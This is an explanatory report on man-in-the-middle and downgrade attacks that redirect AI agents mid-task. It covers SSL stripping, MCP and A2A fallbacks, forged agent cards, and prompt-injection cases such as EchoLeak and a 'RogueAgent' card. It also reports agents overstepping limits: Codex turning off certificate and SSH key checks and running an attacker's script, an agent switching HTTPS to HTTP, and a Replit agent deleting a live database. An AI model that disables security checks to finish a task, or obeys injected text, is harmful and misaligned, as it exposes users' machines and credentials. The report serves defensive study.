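# Protocol downgrade and man-in-the-middle attacks that redirect an AI agent's goals mid-workflow

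## What connections does an agent depend on, and what can someone in the middle of them do?

An AI agent uses a language model to choose an action, receive the result and choose again until it completes a task, such as booking travel or repairing software. Much of the text it works from arrives over a network, and an attacker who changes that text on the way may change what the agent does next. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker sits between two communicating parties and can read, alter, drop or add messages. A downgrade attack makes the parties use a protocol, version or mode weaker than the strongest one they both support, such as an unencrypted connection instead of an encrypted one. An attacker can combine the two to redirect an agent to another goal while it is still working on the user's task.

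### One turn of the agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, works internally. OpenAI calls everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply a "turn."

Suppose a user asks such an agent to update an outdated library in a software project. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model as an HTTP request. The model returns a tool call (a structured request that software can execute) to fetch the library's release notes. The harness fetches the page, adds its text to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. Next the model may call for a command that edits a file, and the harness adds the command's output to the prompt too. According to Daniel Vaughan's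 *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026), a single turn may run through dozens of these iterations and ends only when the model produces a final message for the user.

A model's context is all the text it receives at a given step. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that OpenAI designed Codex to send the full conversation with every request, although OpenAI's servers could have stored earlier exchanges. If each step adds about *x* characters, then *n* steps send *x* + 2*x* + … + *nx* = *xn*(*n* + 1)/2 characters in total, so the traffic grows with the square of the number of steps. Other agents keep the history on a server, but the model still receives it as text.

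A basic agent of this kind therefore has no protected place for its goal. The goal is a sentence or two of the context, and the model processes it again at every step, along with release notes, command output and its own earlier replies. If an attacker inserts a paragraph into the result of the third of twenty model calls, that paragraph is part of the input to the remaining seventeen unless the agent trims or summarises its history.

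### Four connections that bring in text

The connection between agent and model carries the most information. If each request holds the whole conversation, an eavesdropper who intercepts one request gets the standing instructions, the user's request and every result so far. Someone who can also alter the traffic can rewrite the user's request or the model's reply. The reply contains the tool call, so an attacker who rewrites it can choose the agent's next action without needing the model to follow a malicious instruction. Some agents send this traffic through an API router, a service that forwards requests to model providers and sees them unencrypted. The user has then deliberately added an intermediary, and whether it can be trusted matters as much as whether the network can.

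Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic proposed in November 2024 as a common way to connect agents to data sets, tools and other software (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*). A host application connects to MCP servers, which offer tools, resources and prompts (Zheng and Zhang, 2026, *AgentRFC*). Whereas a traditional web interface returns data in a structure fixed in advance, an MCP tool returns natural-language text that the model takes into its reasoning, and that text can contain instructions. Tool descriptions also enter the context, before any tool has run. Some MCP servers run on the user's own machine and exchange data with the agent through the operating system. A network attacker cannot reach that link, although the server may itself fetch material from the internet.

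A browsing agent also connects to websites for pages, documentation and software packages. It gets their addresses during the task, from the user's message, search results or links on pages it has already fetched, and some begin with plain "http". Kong and colleagues divide communication more coarsely into user-agent, agent-agent and agent-environment, grouping tools with other outside resources. Separating tools from websites helps in analyzing network attacks, because an operator can fix a tool server's address and expected identity once but cannot do so for the open web.

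Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google proposed in April 2025, is a protocol for connections between agents. An agent publishes a card listing its skills and security requirements, which another agent uses to find it and hand over a task. Text altered on this link can spread to agents whose own connections are sound. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of threats to agents with access to email, calendars and local files, points out that an agent that accepts a tampered message may summarise, reuse or relay it.

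### HTTP, HTTPS and what TLS provides

HTTP is the protocol clients use to send requests to web servers and receive responses. It does not protect these messages itself, so any device that relays them, from a café's Wi-Fi router to an internet provider's equipment, can read or change them. HTTPS is HTTP carried over TLS (Transport Layer Security), which keeps the messages' contents secret, detects changes to them and authenticates the server.

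At the start of a TLS connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties a cryptographic key to a name such as example.com. The client checks that the certificate is currently valid, covers the name the client asked for and comes from an authority the client trusts. The two sides also derive session keys, which never cross the network, as Comparitech's *What is a man in the middle attack* notes. They use these keys to encrypt each block of data and attach a check value that nobody without the keys can compute. If a single byte changes in transit, the check fails and the connection closes.

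Snyk's *Insecure Inter-Agent Communication*, a lesson from a software security company, describes what can happen without these protections. Its scenario is invented, so it shows how the attacks work but not how often they succeed. An engineer with permission to test a fleet of cooperating agents finds that they communicate without TLS. The messages use a compact binary format that looks unreadable at first, but the files that define it are in the team's shared repository, and she uses them to read every task assignment. Nothing detects changes to the messages, so she edits an assignment in transit, and a worker agent goes after a restricted "Resource Z" instead of "Resource X". The agents also have no way to prove their identity. When she registers a copy of the coordinator's description, the other agents start sending their status updates and task requests to her machine.

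Without authentication, the other two protections fail as well. If a client encrypts its traffic but skips the certificate check, an attacker in the middle can set up one TLS connection with the client, using the attacker's own certificate, and a second with the real server. The encryption and the check values work correctly on both connections, but the attacker can decrypt, read and rewrite everything that passes between them. Packt's *7. of Information Disclosure*, an entry in a catalogue of threats for software designers, lists the omissions that make this possible: not comparing the hostname with the certificate, not checking whether a known authority signed it, and not checking for expiry or revocation. An agent can therefore use HTTPS and still have no protection against a man in the middle.

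Even when TLS works correctly, it protects only one connection, and any service where that connection ends can read the contents. TLS also doesn't ensure that what the server sends is safe. If someone plants instructions in a web page, the site will deliver them over HTTPS, and a model may follow them as if the user had written them. This is the ordinary form of indirect prompt injection, and it requires a way to get text onto a page the agent will visit. A man in the middle doesn't need access to the site. If the connection is unprotected, the attacker can alter any response the agent receives over it, including one from a source the user has good reason to trust, and can choose the step at which to do it.

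### The attacker on the network

MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, distinguishes a man in the middle from an attacker who only sniffs traffic. The man in the middle often modifies messages before delivering them, without either end knowing. MITRE's *Content Injection* (2023) also covers attacks "from the side", in which an attacker who is not directly on the path sends the client a forged reply, trying to beat the real server's answer. Attackers often get this access by controlling an upstream network, such as an internet provider's. MITRE's examples include Disco, malware that reached victims' machines through content injected into DNS, HTTP and SMB replies.

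Protocol designers usually assume a worst case called the Dolev–Yao model, in which the attacker controls the whole network and can intercept, modify, replay and inject messages, but cannot break sound encryption without the key. Replay can work because the old message is genuine. Snyk's engineer rebroadcasts a "priority override" that an administrator sent hours earlier, and the agents drop their tasks to obey it.

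Zheng and Zhang take the Dolev–Yao attacker as their starting point and add three abilities that matter for language models:

- Prompt injection: the attacker puts directives into tool output, and the model treats them as instructions.
- Capability inflation: the attacker forges or exaggerates the manifest in which a tool or agent declares what it can do, and so gains access to operations beyond its authorisation.
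- Delegation amplification: an agent that has received a permission passes it on more widely than the original grant allowed. Zheng and Zhang state the rule this breaks as a condition on sets, namely that whatever agent *A* delegates to agent *B* must be a subset of *A*'s own original capabilities.

Prompt injection does the most to change what a network attacker can achieve. In conventional software, a forged message can trigger only the actions that the receiving program's code allows for that kind of message. In an agent, text in almost any field may influence what the agent does next. Zheng and Zhang note that the "parser" is a language model, which behaves probabilistically, so an insertion that works once may fail the next time. An attacker who controls the channel can choose what text arrives, but whether the model acts on it has to be tested.

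Zheng and Zhang divide an agent protocol into six layers and compare four protocols, including MCP and A2A. Transport security is the only layer they find complete in all four specifications, because all four inherit TLS from the layer below. In practice, TLS protects the connection only if the operator has turned it on and the client checks certificates, and a successful downgrade removes that protection. The layers above offer little protection in its place. For example, the MCP specification requires servers to sanitise tool output, but Zheng and Zhang found that the reference software did not do so. Even if a server complied, a man in the middle could alter the text after it left the server. Only a check at the receiving end could catch that, and the specification recommends such a check but does not require it.

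### How OWASP describes the threat

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, published a Top 10 for agentic applications on 9 December 2025, which it says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners helped develop (OWASP, 2025). The seventh entry, ASI07 (ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative), is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by one of the list's leaders (Sotiropoulos, 2026), gives the cause as "Lack of encryption, authentication, or semantic validation" in exchanges between agents, and the result as tampering, replay or goal manipulation.

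OWASP's ASI07 entry covers both man-in-the-middle and protocol downgrade attacks. Velida's *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents*, a developer's guide to the entry, lists an attacker who intercepts unencrypted messages and injects hidden instructions that alter the agents' goals. In a protocol downgrade, which Velida lists separately, attackers coerce agents into weaker communication modes so that malicious commands look like valid exchanges. *OWASP ASI07*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists the same two attacks and adds that a forced legacy mode lets an attacker inject objectives or risk parameters. The OWASP guidelines that Velida reproduces include "Disable weak or legacy communication modes".

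ASI07 mainly covers messages between agents, which leaves out much of the traffic described above. Velida's own application is one agent with twelve tools, and Velida regards it as entirely outside the entry. PointGuard AI reads the entry more broadly and includes a spoofed MCP endpoint. An altered web page fits better under the first entry, ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", which Sotiropoulos explains as "When an agent gets steered toward someone else's objectives". ASI01 describes the effect, whatever route the text took, including the one ASI07 describes. The launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, names a known case for ASI01 and for five other entries, but none for ASI07.

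### What counts as goal redirection

Goal redirection occurs when an attacker changes what an agent's later actions are meant to achieve, while the user's request stays the same. Sotiropoulos gives an example based on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A user asks for a summary of an email thread, and a message in the thread contains hidden text asking for the full conversation and earlier attachments. The agent goes from summarising the thread to sending its contents out of the organisation. The hidden text arrived by email, with no man in the middle, but an attacker who inserted the same text into an unprotected response would be seeking the same result. EchoLeak was a demonstration, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly reported agent events, records no documented harm to a customer from it.

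Eavesdropping differs from redirection because it exposes data without changing the agent's task. An attacker can also redirect an agent in order to steal data. *ACIArena* (2026), a test suite for attacks that spread between agents, lists tampering with messages in transit as an attack method. It distinguishes two possible objectives: hijacking, in which the system departs from the user's instruction, and exfiltration, in which agents expose confidential information. Both happen at once in the EchoLeak example.

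False data is harder to distinguish from a false goal. In ClawTrap's *Fabricated News Injection*, a demonstration with a browsing agent, a user asks what is on bbc.com, and a man in the middle replaces the whole page with invented headlines. GPT-5-mini summarised them confidently. The user got a wrong answer, but the agent was still doing what the user had asked, so its goal had not changed. The distinction is less clear when forged text presents what the attacker wants as a step in the user's own task, such as by claiming that an installation will fail unless the agent first uploads a certain file. This can reasonably be called redirection once the agent uploads the file, because the user's task never required the upload and it serves only the attacker.

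Agents also depart from their tasks when no attacker is present. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) lists behavioural drift and interception of the A2A channel as separate threats. Drift is an agent's gradual departure from its explicit constraints under sustained pressure from its environment. OWASP's tenth entry, on rogue agents, covers both causes. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises it as agents "drifting or being compromised". Kumar and colleagues' catalogue includes 92 failures that no adversary triggered, 87 of which did real harm. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a change freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The catalogue collects public reports, so it cannot show how common such failures are, but it does establish that an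 agent's departure from its instructions is not by itself evidence that anyone has tampered with its traffic.

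## How can an attacker move an agent's traffic from HTTPS to plain HTTP?

Security writers use "downgrade" for several things. An attacker can keep a client on plain HTTP when the site offers HTTPS, push a TLS connection to an older version, or make an agent protocol such as MCP or A2A fall back to an older or unauthenticated mode. Some writers also use it for an HTTPS connection that accepts any certificate. Only the move to plain HTTP removes the encryption, but an attacker doesn't always need to remove it.

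### SSL stripping

The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike demonstrated SSL stripping in 2009 with a tool called sslstrip (SSL was the predecessor of TLS). The attack doesn't break any encryption. It prevents the client from ever starting an encrypted connection. Suppose an agent follows a link to a documentation site, and the link begins with "http":

1. The client sends its first request over HTTP. Normally the server would answer with a redirect to its HTTPS address.
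2. The attacker intercepts the request and opens a separate HTTPS connection to the server.
3. The attacker fetches the page over that connection and passes it to the client over HTTP, after changing the "https" links in it to "http".
4. The client follows one of those links, again over HTTP, and the attacker repeats the process.

To the server, this looks like a normal HTTPS visit. The client never receives a certificate to check, so it reports no error. A person might notice that the browser's padlock is missing, but an HTTP library doesn't display one.

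The attack can't start on an HTTPS request if the client checks the certificate, so the attacker needs a request sent over plain HTTP. That request might come from an old "http" link in a user's message or a configuration file, a tool that assumes HTTP when an address has no prefix, or an HTTPS site that redirects to an HTTP one. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) point out in *HTTPS by default* that many plain HTTP connections are invisible to users because the site redirects them to HTTPS at once. These connections may be even less visible to an agent's model. If the harness follows redirects itself and adds only the final page to the context, nothing in the context shows that one step was unprotected.

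### HSTS and the clients that apply it

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), defined in RFC 6797 in 2012, prevents most of these downgrades. A site sends a header over HTTPS that requires clients to use only HTTPS for a stated period, often a year. A client that supports HSTS stores the rule and changes any later "http" address for that site to "https" before it sends anything. It must also refuse the connection if the certificate check fails. Clients ignore the header if it arrives over plain HTTP, where an attacker could have forged or altered it.

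The rule can't protect a client's first visit, because the client hasn't received it yet. Browser makers address this with a preload list, a file of HTTPS-only sites that ships inside the browser. Site owners have to apply to be listed, and many never do.

HSTS therefore works only if the client stores rules or comes with a list, and much of the software that agents use to fetch pages does neither. The table shows default behaviour.

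| Client | Applies HSTS | Follows a redirect from HTTPS to HTTP | Warns before using HTTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, since autumn 2026 | Yes, with a preload list | Asks first on public sites | Yes |
| curl (command line) | Only if the user names a file for the rules | Only if the user turns on redirects | No |
| GNU Wget (command line) | Yes, without a preload list | Yes | No |
| Requests (Python library) | No | Yes | No |
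| Java's built-in HttpClient | No | No | No |

The Requests library removes the login header when a redirect leaves HTTPS, which protects the user's password or token but not the text that comes back. Even a tool that stores HSTS rules may get little benefit from them in an agent. Many coding agents run each task in a fresh container, so the tool starts each task without the rules it stored earlier unless the operator saves the file.

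Google has gone further than HSTS by making Chrome ask permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. Thompson and colleagues announced the change in October 2025, to start with version 154 a year later. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues reported in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (21 October 2026) that it was on by default for all users. They explain that the older "Not Secure" label was too weak because people overlook it, it never appears for a brief redirect, and it appears only after the data has been exposed.

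The new setting leaves two gaps for agents. It doesn't cover private addresses, such as those inside a company network, which internal tool servers often use, because it is hard to get a trusted certificate for a name that no one uniquely owns. The warning also lets the user continue, and when an agent operates the browser, that choice may fall to the model.

### The chance of at least one plain HTTP request

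Even a small share of plain HTTP can matter in a long task, because an attacker needs only one unprotected request. If each of *n* requests independently has a probability *p* of using HTTP, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Thompson and colleagues mention 1 in 50 as a rough figure for Chrome navigations. Agents may differ, but at that rate a workflow of 200 requests has a 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, chance of including at least one over HTTP. Keeping that chance below 5% would require no more than about 1 request in 3,900 to use HTTP.

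Assuming independence makes the figure too high for many workflows, because requests to the same site tend to use the same scheme. If the 200 requests go to 20 sites, and each site has a 2% chance of using HTTP, the probability falls to 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. An agent that contacts only a few fixed HTTPS services may have no exposure. These probabilities cover only whether at least one request uses HTTP. For an attack to succeed, the attacker must also be on the path of that request, and the model must act on the inserted text.

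### Pushing TLS to an older version

A TLS client first lists the versions it supports, and the server picks one. The two sides have no keys yet, so the list travels unencrypted and a man in the middle can delete the newest version from it. Attackers once had an even easier method, because browsers retried failed connections with an older version. An attacker could break connections until the browser reached SSL 3.0. The POODLE attack of 2014 used this fallback to decrypt parts of the traffic.

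RFC 8446, the 2018 standard for TLS 1.3, lets the client detect such interference. At the end of the handshake, each side sends a check value computed over all the handshake messages. If the attacker has altered the client's list, the values don't match and the connection closes. Earlier versions had this check too, but an attacker who broke a weak, outdated key exchange quickly enough could forge the value.

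The standard therefore requires servers to mark downgrades in the 32-byte random value they send during the handshake. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 negotiates TLS 1.2, it must set the last eight bytes of that value to the letters "DOWNGRD" followed by the byte 01. For older versions, the final byte is 00. A client that offered TLS 1.3 must end the connection if it finds the marker. An attacker can't remove the marker undetected in the usual TLS 1.2 key exchange, because the server signs the random value. Static RSA, an older method, has no such signature, so the marker offers less protection there.

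Forcing a connection onto an older TLS version is the least useful downgrade for redirecting an agent. A well-configured TLS 1.2 connection still protects the traffic, so the attacker needs a second weakness, in the older version itself, to insert any text.

### What MCP requires of the connection

*Streamable HTTP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which sets MCP's rules for remote servers, doesn't require HTTPS for the address where a server receives tool calls. It requires servers to check which website a request came from and recommends that they authenticate all connections, though developers may skip authentication for a good reason.

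Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization, the process by which a server grants a client access, optional. If a server uses it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires HTTPS for the service that issues access tokens. It also requires compliance with the communication rules of OAuth 2.1, the underlying login standard, which call for TLS or an equivalent wherever tokens are sent. A server open to anyone sends no tokens, so these rules don't apply to it, and the transport rules don't stop its operator from running it over plain HTTP.

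A flaw in the program mcp-remote shows the harm that plain HTTP can allow. The program is small and lets applications built for local MCP servers connect to remote ones. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-6514, which affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and is rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity. When a server required the user to log in, mcp-remote took the address of the login page from the server's reply and passed it to the operating system to open. A specially constructed address could run commands on the user's computer.

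JFrog described two ways to exploit this flaw. The user could connect to a malicious server, or someone on the same network could alter a legitimate server's replies if the user had connected to it over HTTP. HTTPS would have stopped only the second attack. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw itself. Ordinary code acted on the forged address, so the attacker didn't have to manipulate a model.

### Forcing MCP back to an older version

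Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the current version of MCP, 2026-07-28, removed the opening handshake in which client and server agreed on a version. Each request now includes its protocol version. Under Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a server that doesn't support that version must return an error listing the versions it does support, and the client should retry with one of them.

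Many servers still use the old handshake, so a client that supports both sends a request in the new form to find out which one the server uses. If it gets back an HTTP "400 Bad Request" error with an empty or unfamiliar body, the client concludes that the server is old and starts the old handshake. It may then fall back again, to a transport that MCP deprecated in 2025.

On an unprotected connection, an attacker can trigger MCP's fallback by answering the first request with an empty error. Working TLS would prevent this forgery, but MCP's negotiation has no check of its own like the signed marker in TLS. Zheng and Zhang, writing before the current version came out, propose that a protocol in an ambiguous state should default to its most restrictive behaviour, whereas MCP's fallback favours compatibility.

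An attacker who can forge the error can also rewrite tool results, which is the more direct way to change what an agent does. The older versions still offer extra openings because they let a server send its own requests to the client in the middle of a task, for example to ask the client's model for text. The current version forbids such free-standing requests. Akamai, an internet security company, also lists protocol-managed sessions and less mature authentication among the risks of earlier versions.

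The effect may also outlast the attack. Clients should remember which kind of server they found, and may keep that record after a restart. *Protocol versions*, part of the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its TypeScript library, warns that an outdated record of an old server "succeeds silently" once the server has been upgraded. A forged error on a hotel network could therefore leave a laptop using the old version after it leaves that network, if the real server still accepts that version.

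How exposed a client is depends partly on which library it uses:

- The TypeScript library uses the old handshake unless the developer changes the setting. Its automatic mode tries the new version and falls back without an error, while a client pinned to the new version refuses to connect to an old server.
- The Ruby library negotiates automatically by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions*, and has a mode that requires the new version.

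The TypeScript library's automatic mode avoids the mistake browsers made before POODLE, which was to retry failed connections with older protocol versions. Over HTTP, if the server doesn't respond or fails, the library reports an error and stops. Outside a browser, an attacker who can only block encrypted traffic therefore can't force the old version.

### What A2A requires

A2A is stricter about HTTPS. AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, a guide that quotes version 1.0 of the specification, gives the rule as "Production deployments MUST use HTTPS". But validating the server's certificate is only a recommendation for clients (*should*), so a developer can follow every requirement and still build a client that accepts an attacker's certificate.

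An A2A agent's card lists the agent's addresses and the protocol version each one uses. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), the client takes the first entry it can use and names the version in a header on each request. If the header is missing, the server must assume version 0.3. An attacker who can alter the traffic could attempt a downgrade by deleting the header or removing the newer entries from the card. A server that supports only 1.0 answers a 0.3 request with an error, so the downgrade works only where the operator has kept 0.3 available. The official libraries include a mode for doing so.

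Optional protections create a similar problem. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, tested an implementation of ACP, a protocol that merged into A2A in August 2025. ACP supports message signatures but doesn't require them, and they found that configurations without strict enforcement allowed tampering and data theft. They assessed A2A only from published literature. Zhang (2026), in *Security Analysis of Multi-agents Secured Communication and Limitations of Existing Protocols*, notes that A2A doesn't require signed messages either. If a gateway decrypts the traffic and passes it on, the receiving agent has no standard way to tell whether the gateway changed it.

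### HTTPS that accepts any certificate

Coder is a platform companies use to run remote development environments. Its AI Bridge Proxy carries requests from developers' AI tools to the company's Coder server. OSV's *CVE-2026-55436* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that the proxy by default accepted any TLS certificate from that server. The developers had written a secure setting, but the program applied it only when the operator configured another proxy upstream.

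Coder introduced the flaw in version 2.30.0 and fixed it in versions 2.32.7, 2.33.8 and 2.34.2. It has a severity score of 7.4 out of 10. The attacker needs no account and no action by a user, and could seriously compromise confidentiality and integrity. The difficulty of the attack lowers the score, because the attacker must be on the network path between the proxy and the Coder server. If both run on the same machine, the flaw has practically no effect.

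OSV's *GHSA-84rm-42xw-mx52* (2026), a fuller advisory on the same flaw, lists ways to reach that position. An attacker on the local network can send false addresses to direct traffic to the wrong machine, or can poison the DNS records that translate names into addresses. Someone who controls the proxy's environment variables can redirect its traffic without touching the network. The attacker could then read session tokens, the users' own keys for model providers, and complete prompts and replies. They could also rewrite the tool calls in those replies.

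Anthropic's security team was among those who reported the flaw to Coder. Neither entry mentions an attack. Anyone inspecting the proxy's configuration would have seen a correct "https" address. The developers had left the check off, but agents sometimes switch it off themselves.

### Forged agent cards

An attacker can also intercept an exchange between agents without a position on the network, by getting one agent to send its work to the wrong address. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare describes "shadowing", in which a forged card copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. The client then opens an HTTPS connection to the attacker's server, which has a valid certificate. The server acts as a man in the middle if it passes the task to the real agent and alters the answer on the way back.

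The attacker still has to get the forged card to the client. A client that fetches the card over HTTPS from the right domain and checks the certificate will receive the real one. Clients may also take cards from a registry or a configuration file, and anyone who can change either of those can substitute a forged card.

*Agent In the Middle*, by the security company LevelBlue, describes an attack that did not involve copying another agent's card. The tester set up four dummy agents on one computer, including a currency converter and a "RogueAgent" described as doing everything well and as the agent the model should always choose. Asked for the value of one pound in dollars, the coordinating model identified the converter as directly relevant but chose RogueAgent. The article reports only one question to an unnamed model, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. The attacker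 must first have taken over one of the listed agents or added a new one.

Digital signatures can reveal that someone has altered a card. The publisher puts the card into a standard form and signs it, and the client checks the signature with the publisher's public key. Version 0.3 of A2A introduced a field for signatures, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to create and check them, but signing remains optional. An attacker can therefore alter a card and delete its signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards won't detect the change.

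A valid signature also doesn't establish that the signer is trustworthy. The card can name the web address where the client should fetch the key, so an attacker can sign a forged card with a new key and include that key's address. The client needs a separate list of the organisations and keys it trusts. Even that list wouldn't have excluded RogueAgent if the tester had taken over a listed agent and its signing key.

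## Why do agents sometimes give up the protection themselves?

In the downgrades described so far, an attacker or a developer removes the protection. An agent that can run commands can also remove it on its own, because most command-line tools let whoever runs them turn off certificate verification.

### A failed check as an obstacle

When a certificate check fails, a browser shows the user a full-page warning, while a command-line tool closes the connection and prints a short error. An agent's model receives that error in its context, just as it would a missing-file error, and chooses its next action with the task still unfinished. It can tell the user, look for the cause, try another source or repeat the request with the check turned off. Turning off the check usually takes one extra option, which GNU Wget includes in its error message.

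The error does little to help the model choose. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for fetching data from web addresses, lists several innocent reasons for a failure in *disabling cert checks* (2025). The certificate may have expired, the computer's clock may be wrong, or its list of trusted authorities may be out of date or missing. A developer may also be using a production certificate on a test machine with a different name. Interception makes the check fail too. An agent that treats every failure as a configuration fault may often be right, but it will also accept any attacker who presents a certificate.

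### HvS Consulting's tests on Codex

In *Man-in-the-middle attacks on AI agents in practice* (March 2026), Nico Nußer, a penetration tester at the security company HvS Consulting, tested how OpenAI's Codex responds to such failures. Codex had network access and could run commands without asking for approval each time. Nußer cautions that the risks are not the same in a more restricted or sandboxed set-up.

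The attacking machine sat between Codex and the internet. According to Nußer, an attacker can get into this position on almost any network, for example with a rogue Wi-Fi access point. The machine forwarded traffic to OpenAI's servers unchanged, so the model kept working. It redirected all other web requests to a local server with a self-signed certificate, which no trusted authority had issued. That server returned a page with false instructions for setting up a proxy.

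Nußer first asked Codex for the coming week's weather in Garching. Codex followed the false instructions, downloaded a script with certificate verification turned off, and immediately ran it. The script opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. It also ended the redirection, so Codex could reach real websites again and finish the task without raising suspicion. This was goal redirection because getting a forecast didn't require running an unknown script.

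The second case was the installation of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Nußer found that Codex still tended to ignore certificate mismatches when it used curl, even when it was installing software with elevated permissions. Any code an attacker adds to an installer would run with those permissions.

For the third case, Nußer set up a server that posed as GitHub, the code-hosting site. It copied each repository that Codex requested and added a backdoor. When the certificate check failed, Codex correctly attributed the self-signed certificate to a man in the middle, but then retried the download with the check turned off. Codex didn't inspect the repository for changes, and it ran the malicious script or built it into the project. The harmful code arrived in software that Codex had requested, so the attacker didn't have to persuade the model to follow any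 instruction.

The last case involved SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. An SSH client stores a server's key and warns the user if the server later presents a different one. Codex turned off key checking and set the client to ignore its record of known servers, when it could have asked the user to check the change. The login succeeded, which could let an attacker between the client and the server capture credentials.

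HvS reported the problem to OpenAI before publishing, and OpenAI reproduced and confirmed it. Codex now uses OpenAI's web search tool for weather forecasts, which only partly fixes the first case. Nußer reports that the main problem remains, since Codex still gives up security when doing so might help it complete a task.

OpenAI's confirmation makes it unlikely that the results were a fluke, but the results don't show how often the behaviour occurs. Nußer tested one agent, didn't compare models, and doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate.

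### The same choice with no attacker present

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes in an appendix how an agent in a sealed laboratory network made a similar choice. The laboratory inspected all HTTPS traffic through a proxy with its own certificate, and the researchers had forgotten to install that certificate in one container. The agent's package manager, the program that downloads and installs software, therefore reported a certificate error. The agent worked out that this was a trust problem, changed the package addresses from HTTPS to HTTP and installed everything it needed. Its instructions did not mention TLS or certificates.

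According to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), the change worked because the proxy could intercept plain HTTP without the client having to trust it. The agent had therefore removed the one check that revealed an intermediary. This was less dangerous than it would be for a web page, because that package manager also checks digital signatures on what it installs. The researchers had built this agent to break into machines on the test network, so it may have been more likely than an ordinary assistant to work around an obstacle.

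Ordinary assistants also give up the protection themselves. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and introduced a fault, such as a missing file or an overloaded website. They used a language model to look for unsafe behaviour in the records, and experts agreed with its labels 96.5% of the time. One of their 13 categories, "transport security weakening", covers turning off certificate verification and falling back from HTTPS to HTTP, including cases where an agent only proposed doing so. The table shows how often they recorded it for four agent systems, all running GPT-5.

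| Agent system | Page missing (120 runs) | Too many requests (18 runs) | Page incomplete (18 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw Code | 37 | 13 | 1 |
| Magentic-One | 26 | 3 | 0 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Codex | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The software around the model matters, since the model was the same in every row. Codex had the lowest count, but this doesn't contradict Nußer's results, because Jha and colleagues simulated missing pages and refused requests, and turning off a certificate check can't fix either.

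The experiment used an intercepting proxy to produce the faults, so some agents may have met real certificate errors as well. The proxy alone probably doesn't explain the counts, because Jha and colleagues found only three unsafe behaviours of any kind in 406 successful runs without a simulated error. But an agent that meets an error often switches tools, and the second tool might have rejected a proxy certificate that the first one accepted, since different tools can trust different certificate authorities.

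An earlier study, *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025), found very few cases of agents disabling a security mechanism to avoid an obstacle. Examples include skipping the SSH key check or turning off a database's authentication. The researchers ran five models on 93 software set-up tasks and classified each action. Their percentages imply about 11 such actions out of 12,462, or fewer than one in a thousand. Their detector missed roughly four in ten insecure actions in a hand-labelled sample, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

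A low overall rate is little comfort against a man in the middle. The chance that an agent bypasses a check on a given connection is roughly

P(check fails) × P(agent bypasses it, given that it fails).

In ordinary work, an agent rarely meets a bad certificate, so it rarely gives up the protection. An attacker can present a bad certificate on every connection. How much protection is left then depends on how often the agent gives it up when it meets one, which neither Jha and colleagues nor Kozak and colleagues measured.

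### Code that skips verification

Programmers were turning off certificate checks long before agents existed. Curl has verified certificates by default since October 2002. In February 2025, Stenberg searched GitHub for two common ways of turning verification off in curl's programming library. The first search matched about 140,000 repositories and the second about another 153,000. Some of these uses are legitimate, such as when the program checks the certificate another way, but Stenberg took a quick look and found many that were careless. Stenberg lists three security flaws of this kind published in 2024, including one in Google's Nest devices, and writes that developers can nearly always fix the failed check properly with a little more work.

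The habit extends beyond curl. *Okara* (2026), a study of Android apps, found faulty certificate-validation code in 3,944 of them. Many skipped validation entirely. Others checked only the certificate's validity dates, a test that an attacker's certificate can easily pass.

Language models learn to program from public code, and the available measurements show that they occasionally reproduce this habit. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) had five models write solutions to 4,442 Java tasks and scanned the results for flaws. Missing certificate validation made up between 0% and 4.3% of each model's vulnerabilities, or about 14 cases in total across some 22,000 programs. Many of the tasks were short exercises that didn't need a network connection, so this figure doesn't measure how often a model skips the check when it writes code that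 does need one.

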